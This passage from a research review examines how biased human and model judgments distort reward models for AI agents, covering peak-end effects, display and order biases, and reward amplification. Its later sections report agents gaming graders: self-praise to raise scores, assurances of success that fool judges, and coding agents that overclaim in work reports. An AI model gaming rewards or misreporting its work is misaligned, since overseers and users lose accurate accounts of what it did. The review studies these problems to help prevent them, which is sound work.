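Squaring removes the direction of a shift and makes small shifts hard to detect. If A's chance rises from 50% to 60%, disagreement rises only from 49% to 50%. Detecting that rise would take about 39,000 comparisons per group, whereas comparing A's share of the votes directly would take about 390 labels per display. The direct test also doesn't need repeats, so each rater can judge each pair once, in a randomly chosen display.

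When a test uses many different pairs of runs, the developer has to decide in advance how to define the direction of a shift in votes. For example, the test could measure whether the graph increases votes for the longer run, the run with the stronger finish or the run that caused damage.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed existing ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. For two differently worded questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average differed by only 1.1 points. For two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety controls, 24.2% rated the versions that far apart, and the average fell by 14.9 points. Similar shares of people gave widely different ratings in both cases, but the average shifted substantially only for the reactor requests. Some of that shift may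 be reasonable, since one version asked to "rapidly increase reactivity" and the other to maximise power output.

### Whether an inconsistent answer is a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a label reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with other labels. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate each with ratings, on a 100-point scale, that the same person gave to the same AI response on different occasions.

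| Type | Example | Ratings | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
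| Genuine preference, possibly still unsettled | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers classified 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same response differed by at least 15 points. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each type is among ratings overall. The classification also depended on the researchers' own judgment, for example that nobody could have a genuine preference about a greeting.

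The four checks test whether a rater answers consistently over time, across equivalent wordings, across different orders and across related items. A rater can pass all four and still apply the wrong standard. Someone who always takes "better" to mean "faster" will be very consistent, so the developer also needs to ask some raters how they understood the question.

For a basic check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This takes little time for short responses. But at a 5% repeat rate, 15 repeats requires about 300 items per rater, or 100 hours if each item is a trajectory that takes 20 minutes to judge. For long trajectories, estimating the consistency of the raters as a group is more realistic than estimating it for each rater.

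Ghafouri and colleagues warn mainly about filtering raters by consistency. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They simulated panels of five people. In their detailed results, the majority changed for 17 requests when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. It is unclear whether the 18.6% combines the two counts.

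These changes don't show that filtering made the verdicts more accurate. Inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so filtering also removed many of the more permissive people, who may have really disagreed with the others about harm. The measure of inconsistency could also penalise careful raters, because it compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic with how much they vary in general. Someone who sees large differences among five requests about privacy can score as less consistent than someone who calls all five very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering on these measures improves a reward model.

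A new survey on wording had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm questions. Two participants (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart to equivalent questions. The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | What it can fix | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising which run comes first | A systematic advantage for one position | Errors in individual labels |
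| Using each format equally often for every agent | An advantage for agents that happen to appear in a flattering format | Errors that both formats cause |
| Access to the full record | Missing evidence | Evidence that raters never open |
| Rater training | Misunderstandings about the standard | Influences that raters don't notice |
| A "cannot tell" option | Forced guesses | Difficult choices that raters avoid |
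| Averaging over presentations | Equal and opposite errors | Errors in the same direction |

Access to the record helps only if raters use it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked people's mouse movements while they compared two AI responses. People reread a response in about half of all trials but rarely went back to the user's request. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between raters, but long reading times were associated with lower agreement, perhaps because hard cases take longer. Links from claims to the evidence can help raters find the relevant part of a long log, and a developer can record whether raters open the links.

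Training can change which standard people apply, as the delivery-game experiments showed, but higher agreement after training doesn't prove that the labels are more accurate. In Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh's *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), 77 online workers rated chatbot replies. Those who saw a reference reply with a score of 100 generally gave more consistent ratings, but their ratings were also closer to 100. A worked example in training could similarly make every rater copy the same score, so the developer should test trained raters on pairs with known answers.

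A "cannot tell" option should be separate from a tie, because a rater who can't see whether the addresses were preserved hasn't judged the two runs equally good. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) gives its raters both options. *TasteRoute* (2026), which collects preferences between videos, also asks raters why they couldn't judge, for example because of a playback problem or an unclear prompt. For agents, the reasons could include missing evidence and running out of time. If many raters report missing evidence, the developer should fix the display.

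Some raters choose ties much more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators with higher tie rates agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. For agent trajectories, an alternative is to make raters choose one of two runs but let them mark the choice as a guess, as in *PADMÉ* (2026). The developer can then leave guesses out of training but still keep a record of them.

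### When averaging only mixes two biases

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer agent A if they considered the whole record and applied the intended standard. The table shows A's share of the votes under two displays that distort it in different ways.

| Situation | Log | Graph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are equal and opposite | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Only the graph causes an error | 70% | 50% | 60% |
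| Both cause errors in the same direction | 55% | 45% | 50% |

Averaging works in the first case. In the second, the developer would do better to use only the log. In the third, both displays understate A's support, perhaps because both end with B's payment repair. Any weighted average of the two would therefore also be too low.

Averaging works better for order because swapping the runs also swaps any advantage of coming first. Suppose A's total is 1 point higher than B's, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If coming first is worth another point, A's chance is 88% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which ranks the agents correctly but slightly understates the difference between them.

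A log and a graph have no such symmetry. The developer can tell whether their errors cancel out only by checking judgments against correct answers, so the test needs some pairs where the better run is known. If raters judge more of these pairs correctly with one display, the developer should use that display rather than average the labels from both. If neither is clearly better, keeping the labels from each display separate at least preserves the disagreement for later analysis.

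### Replacing raters with model judges

An AI model can compare far more trajectories than a person can, and a developer can easily show it every pair in several presentations. But presentation affects models too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted a language model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings.

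*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on long computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. People recorded themselves completing pairs of similar tasks. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that a recording of competent work no longer matched the request. In one design task, for example, the instruction called for a triangle but the recording showed a pentagon.

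Some judges received the whole trajectory in one request, while others could use tools to search it and open selected screenshots. The table shows results for two models on the 528 harder cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Judge | How it saw the record | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
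|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Through tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Through tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

The 80.9% was the best result of any judge. Tools helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen worse, mainly because Qwen rejected more good runs. The software that gave the models their tools also managed their memory and selection of screenshots, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. It does show that developers can't assume a format that suits one model will suit another.

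Across all judges, unwanted side effects were the hardest type of failure to identify. One judge approved a run that had posted to a company-wide channel without being asked. That is a serious weakness when judging a run like B's, where the requested repair works but some addresses are gone. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The bad runs were human recordings with subtle mismatches, while real agents also fail in other ways, such as getting stuck in loops.

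*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) comes closest to the full presentation test. It studied how three models that return a choice or score without written reasoning judged jokes, summaries and responses to requests, not trajectories. Agrawal and Mamidi repeated some requests to the models unchanged, then measured the effect of changing the presentation but not the texts. In one test, they told the models that 80% of previous readers preferred one text and 20% the other, then reversed the figures. The table shows the results for humour.

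| Model | Agreement with people | Choices changed when repeated | Choices changed by reversing the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.4% | 3.15% | 22.00% |
| Clef Flash | 67.5% | 3.02% | 10.13% |
| Perplexity Decider | 76.8% | 0.08% | 40.40% |

Perplexity Decider agreed most closely with people and almost never changed its answer to an identical request, but the endorsements also influenced it most. A developer who checked only repeatability would therefore have chosen the model most easily swayed by endorsements. An agent's closing message that describes the work as a success could have a similar effect, although this study didn't test that.

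When Agrawal and Mamidi asked for the worse text instead of the better one, Clef Flash chose the same response as both more and less helpful in 67.73% of pairs. Position effects were smaller and varied between models. Jev favoured the second text on all three tasks, by up to 6.1 percentage points, while Clef Flash showed almost no position preference.

Model judges therefore need the same test as human raters, which costs much less to run on models. The developer can swap the order, remove the closing message, reverse the question, and compare giving the judge the full record with letting it read the record through tools. Some trajectories should also go to human raters, who need the same evidence and standard as the model. Otherwise, a disagreement between the two may only mean that they saw different records. For this reason, *RideWay* (2026) gives its human referees the scoring rules and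 the state of the system as well as the transcript.

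## What distorted labels teach a reward model

Even a well-tested protocol lets some distorted labels through, and the reward model learns from them along with the accurate ones. The agent then learns from the reward model.

### How a biased choice becomes a wrong step value

Raters who follow the peak-end rule score agent A at 3 and agent B at 5, and this difference of 2 makes them prefer B about 88% of the time. A reward model that adds up step values can match those choices only if B's total is 2 higher than A's. The true totals are 18 for A and 7 for B, so B's should be 11 lower. To fit the choices, the model therefore has to learn step values that overstate B's total relative to A's by 13.

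The choices don't determine which place. Suppose the model starts with the correct value for every kind of step, and training then changes those values until they fit. Any of these changes would work:

| Where the 13 units go | Learned values | What the agent gains from |
|---|---|---|
| The payment repair | Repair worth 18 instead of 5 | Breaking the payment page and repairing it |
| All kinds of step | Cosmetic fix worth 1.96 instead of 1, ordinary bug fix worth 1.56 instead of 3 | Making cosmetic fixes instead of fixing bugs |
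| A banner announcing success, shown only at the end of B | Banner worth 13 instead of 0 | Ending every run with a banner |

In the first case, the reward model correctly subtracts 5 for breaking the page but adds 18 for repairing it, so the agent gains 13 each time it does both, and the shop is no better off. Training by small corrections would produce the second case from this pair alone, because it changes the score of each kind of step in proportion to how often that step appears. The third case is the easiest for an agent to exploit, since a banner takes almost no work. If the reward model also takes a step's position into account, the agent may learn to save its most impressive repair for last, leaving customers waiting to pay.

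More pairs from the same raters would add contradictions. Agent C makes six cosmetic fixes, so its peak-end score is 1.

| Pair | Peak-end scores | What the summing model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| A, and A stopping after three fixes | 3 and 3 | A bug fix is worth 0 |
| C, and C stopping after three fixes | 1 and 1 | A cosmetic fix is worth 0 |
| A and C | 3 and 1 | Six bug fixes are worth 2 more than six cosmetic fixes |
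| B, and B with the logout | 5 and 2.5 | Logging out is worth −2.5 |

The first three conclusions can't all be true, so the reward model learns a compromise that depends on which pairs are most common. An agent trained on the last one learns to stay logged in to the server. A developer can look for contradictory labels by holding some out of training and having the model predict them. If the predictions fail mainly when the two runs differ in length, the raters are probably neglecting length.

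### Why more labels remove random error but not shared bias

If raters have no real preference between runs with a showy ending and runs without one, chance typically moves the result about 5 percentage points away from an even split with 100 labels, and about half a point with 10,000. But if something pushes the raters toward showy endings by 3 points on average, the result approaches 53%, and more labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong number. Random guesses pull every result toward 50%, which makes the learned differences too small but doesn't change which kind of run scores higher.

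In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate how a reward model changes when stressful working conditions shift raters' judgment. If 20% of labels come from such conditions, and the conditions raise the preference for one kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a 53% preference instead of 50% gives that kind of response an extra reward of about 0.12.

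The bias can arise without raters influencing one another, but similarity between raters makes it harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and have no data showing that stress affects preference labels. But the arithmetic applies to any shared influence, including a display. A developer who uses one display for the whole project exposes every label to its bias, not just 20% of them.

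### How training enlarges a small bias

An extra reward of 0.12 sounds harmless. Its effect depends on how hard the developer trains the agent to raise its reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the agent's original behaviour. In the ideal case, the share of runs with a showy ending changes as follows:

$$\frac{q_{\text{after}}}{1-q_{\text{after}}} = \frac{q_{\text{before}}}{1-q_{\text{before}}} \times e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

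Here $q$ is the share of runs with the showy ending, $\Delta$ is the extra reward for it, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that 10% of runs had such an ending before training and that runs with and without one otherwise earn the same reward.

| Strength of the penalty | Odds multiplied by | Runs with a showy ending after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 27% |
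| 0.05 | 11 | 55% |

A 3-point bias in the labels can therefore turn an occasional habit into the agent's usual behaviour.

Real runs differ in many other ways too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general condition. A behaviour becomes more common if, across the original model's possible responses, it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the learned reward, and less common if the correlation is negative. With a weak penalty, a few responses with extremely high rewards can make a behaviour more common even if it earns less reward on average. A similar condition applies when a developer skips this training and picks the highest-scoring of several attempts.

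Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop it becoming more common than in the original model. A developer could penalise showy endings in the same way, but would first need to recognise them reliably.

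Reward models can also depart from people's judgments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared models with people on pairs of responses that isolated superficial features, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traces part of the problem to training data in which some features were more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how training on biased labels changes a model's answers. They simulated raters choosing between a biased and an unbiased answer to questions designed to elicit 29 cognitive biases. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After standard training, the rate was 47.9% when the labels favoured each answer equally often, but 1.8% when three labels in four favoured the biased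 answer. Training pushed the model toward whichever answer the labels usually favoured, so it chose the unbiased answer far less often than the raters, who did so 25% of the time.

### Modelling the raters' mistakes

Developers can try to infer people's values from their biased choices. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists primacy and recency among the biases that could affect raters. It suggests either avoiding situations that produce extreme bias or correcting for bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. The second option raises the question of how accurate that model has to be.

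Two earlier papers studied this using demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and a program infers what that person values. Their results apply only indirectly to comparisons.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, for tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the assumed model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof places that difference at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

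Their second result is more encouraging. It assumes that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Simulations in small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game fitted this pattern, as did a test with data from 10 people, who tended to crash the spacecraft because they misjudged gravity.

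The guarantee is little help for the shop agents, because assuming that peak-end raters add up the steps is a large error. Under that assumption, they would choose B about once in 60,000 comparisons, but they choose it 88% of the time. The peak-end rule would also break a similar smoothness condition for comparisons, because its scores jump when the peak switches from a good step to a bad one.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked whether biased behaviour can still help a program learn a person's values when the program knows about the bias. They simulated people with different biases, including "Extremal" people, who care about the best moment of an experience instead of the sum. For every bias except one based on prospect theory, behaviour under at least one setting revealed more about a person's values than perfectly rational behaviour did.

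A driving simulation shows why. Drivers who planned well ahead merged in much the same way whichever of four sets of values they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those values. Some short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while others merged normally. The behaviour of the most short-sighted drivers provided about half the information needed to identify their values.

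When the program wrongly treated people as rational apart from random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. Modelling the right type of bias often helped, even when the modelled strength was wrong. But these people were simulated, and real raters may combine several biases that nobody has described.

The same logic partly works for the shop agents. If a developer knows that raters follow the peak-end rule and that an ordinary bug fix is worth 3, an 88% preference for B implies that B's peak-end score is 5. The payment repair is both B's peak and its end, so it must be worth 5. But raters would make the same choices whether the lost addresses were worth −2 or −4, so no correction can recover that value from their labels. The developer would need different comparisons, such as ones that include segments ending with the loss.

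Horter and colleagues take a less ambitious approach and give suspect labels less influence. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a bias. Training then multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which a label loses half its weight and $k$ controls how sharply the weight falls around that level. With three biased labels in four, this raised the share of unbiased answers from 1.8% to 67.6%.

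The method worked only where the language model could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, results improved by over 80 points. For the four it detected at close to chance, they improved by 1 point at most. Horter and colleagues also needed some questions with known answers to tune the method. Their test questions had a clearly biased answer, but a rater who prefers an agent that finishes strongly may be biased or may have made a considered judgment.

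### Learning a weight for each step

Another option is to stop assuming that every step counts equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted one:

$$W(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^A\,\hat r_t^A, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^A = 1$$

Here $\hat r_t^A$ is the value of step $t$ in trajectory A and $w_t^A$ is its weight. The value can depend on everything up to that step, and the weight can depend on the whole segment. The model learns both from preference labels. Kim and colleagues cite Kahneman's work on remarkable moments as a reason to expect unequal weights.

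The table shows average scores for agents trained with different reward models on three groups of simulated tasks. The last column shows scores for agents trained on the tasks' real rewards.

| Tasks | Plain sum | Sum, with memory of earlier steps | Preference Transformer | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a four-legged robot through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
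| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

In the maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned toward the goal or flipped over, so the model seemed to pick out events that mattered. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the new network design. The new model also did well when a program labelled segments by their plain sum, which doesn't require unequal weights.

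Kim and colleagues supplied all the human labels themselves, which is common in the field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review that found that fewer than half of the methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors. Experts who know what a robot should do may be less swayed by a showy ending than ordinary raters.

A model with flexible weights can fit a bias as closely as a preference. If it puts half the weight on the peak and half on the end, it reproduces the peak-end rule exactly. Because the weights add up to 1, a trajectory with six identical bug fixes gets the same score as one with three.

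The effect of distorted labels depends on how the reward model explains them. Kim and colleagues use the weights to fit the preferences, then drop the weights and train the agent on the step values alone. The table shows two explanations that predict the same choices between A and B.

| | Unequal weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on B's payment repair | 1 | 1/6 |
| Learned value of the repair | 5 | 28 |
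| Weighted scores of A and B | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Chance of preferring B | 88% | 88% |
| Sums used to train the agent, A and B | 18 and 7 | 18 and 30 |

With unequal weights, the bias stays in the weights, so the developer can remove it by dropping them. If the weights are equal, the bias ends up in the value of the repair and the agent learns it. The developer can't tell from the labels which has happened. Dropping the weights can also be a mistake, because they contain part of the preference if the shop's owner really does care most about the payment page.

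This problem remains unsolved, but extra evidence can reduce it. The developer could show the same runs in two displays. If the weights change, they partly reflect how the runs were presented. Pairs of runs where the better one is already known would also help.

Some newer work builds an assumption about peaks into the model. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) studies people who take over from a robot when it goes wrong. One of its hypotheses is that the robot's behaviour seems steadily worse until the person steps in. Another, based on the peak-end rule, is that the behaviour seems to improve until a certain moment and then to get worse. Training under this hypothesis alternates between estimating when that peak occurred and learning values that fit it. The two hypotheses imply opposite rankings of the moments before the peak, so a developer has to choose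 between them carefully.

An agent may also chase peaks when the labels are accurate. According to *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026), some learning algorithms give large rewards too much influence when they spread credit over earlier steps, unless the training method adjusts for variation in its updates. The paper also claims that the human peak-end rule emerges from the same process, which is a strong claim to base on artificial networks. Developers would therefore benefit from checking the reward model's scores before blaming the raters.

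### The pressure toward impressive endings and reports

An agent can usually write an impressive final message with less effort than it takes to do good work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes two similar cases. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON added evaluations of its own answers, calling them helpful or perfect, so its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, got higher scores from a judge by adding assurances of success or repeating the scoring criteria, without making its predictions more accurate. Both additions work like the banner in the invented example.

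Agents that overclaim may have learned to do so in the same way. Smyth and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what graders seem to reward, and sometimes less honest as a result. They also cite a description of agents that optimise for "apparent success". But they measured only how often finished models overclaim, and did not test whether training on favourable ratings caused it.

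In a direct test, the developer would train two copies of the same agent, each on labels from a different group of raters. One group would see each run with its closing message, and the other would see only the actions and results. The developer would then compare how often each copy's reports contradict its logs. If the copy trained on the first group's labels overclaims more, the closing messages are distorting the reward.

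### Spending computation on peaks and endings

Most of the methods above try to correct for the extra weight people put on peaks and endings. *Alignment in Time* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) instead designs an agent system around it. Its method, APEMO, monitors a run for signs of trouble, such as repetition or drifting off topic, and combines them into a "frustration" score. When the score is high for part of a run, APEMO spends more computation on repairing that part and on the ending, and less on turns it treats as unimportant. It does this without retraining the model.

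They tested it on small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters:

| Test | Runs | Compared with | Gain in quality | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 turns | 20 | A simpler peak-end method | 0.079 (14%) | 6% |
| 8 turns | 20 | A method using only emotional signals | 0.187 (43%) | 8% |
| 2 turns | 21 | A simpler peak-end method | 0.052 (8%) | 3% |
| 8 turns, three cooperating agents | 16 | The same agents without control over timing | 0.178 (41%) | 7% |

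All the methods had the same spending limit, but APEMO used more of it. When the cooperating agents already had some control over timing, APEMO's quality advantage shrank to 0.061, and it had no clear advantage in the estimated chance that someone would use the system again.

No human rated any of the output. The system calculated both frustration and the chance of reuse, and Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that they have not validated the method with people. They also don't explain how they scored the quality of a single turn. For a whole run, they define quality as

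$$Q = w_p \max(q_1,\dots,q_T) + w_e\,\frac{q_{T-1}+q_T}{2}$$

where $q_t$ is the quality of turn $t$, and $w_p$ and $w_e$ are the weights on the best turn and the last two. This definition assumes that the peak-end rule is correct, so a higher score can't show that people would prefer the result.

If the two weights are equal and step values stand in for quality, B scores 4 and A scores 3. B would still score 4 without the loss of the addresses at its third step, because that step is neither the best nor one of the last two. The formula therefore doesn't directly reward repairing a bad moment in the middle of a run, although APEMO is designed to make such repairs.

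Shi and DiFranzo argue that people predictably give some moments more weight than others when they evaluate an experience, and that designers should plan for this. The argument is strongest when the experience is a large part of what the user wants. A tutor may lose students who remember only one humiliating exchange, even if the other lessons went well. Checking the end of a run can also improve the work itself, because the user keeps the final state.

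For most agent work, though, the user needs the shop to function more than a pleasant memory of the repair. An agent that uses computation to polish its last message has less left for checking the third step. An agent can also satisfy people while making them worse off, as the shopping chatbots trained on immediate feedback did.

A developer can use signs of trouble to decide where an agent needs more computation without judging the result by its remembered quality. To test whether APEMO improves the work itself, independent reviewers could inspect the final product and any harm recorded in the log, with the closing message removed and without knowing which method produced the run. A second group could rate the full interaction from memory the next day. If only the second group preferred APEMO's runs, the extra computation would have made people remember the work more favorably without improving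 it.
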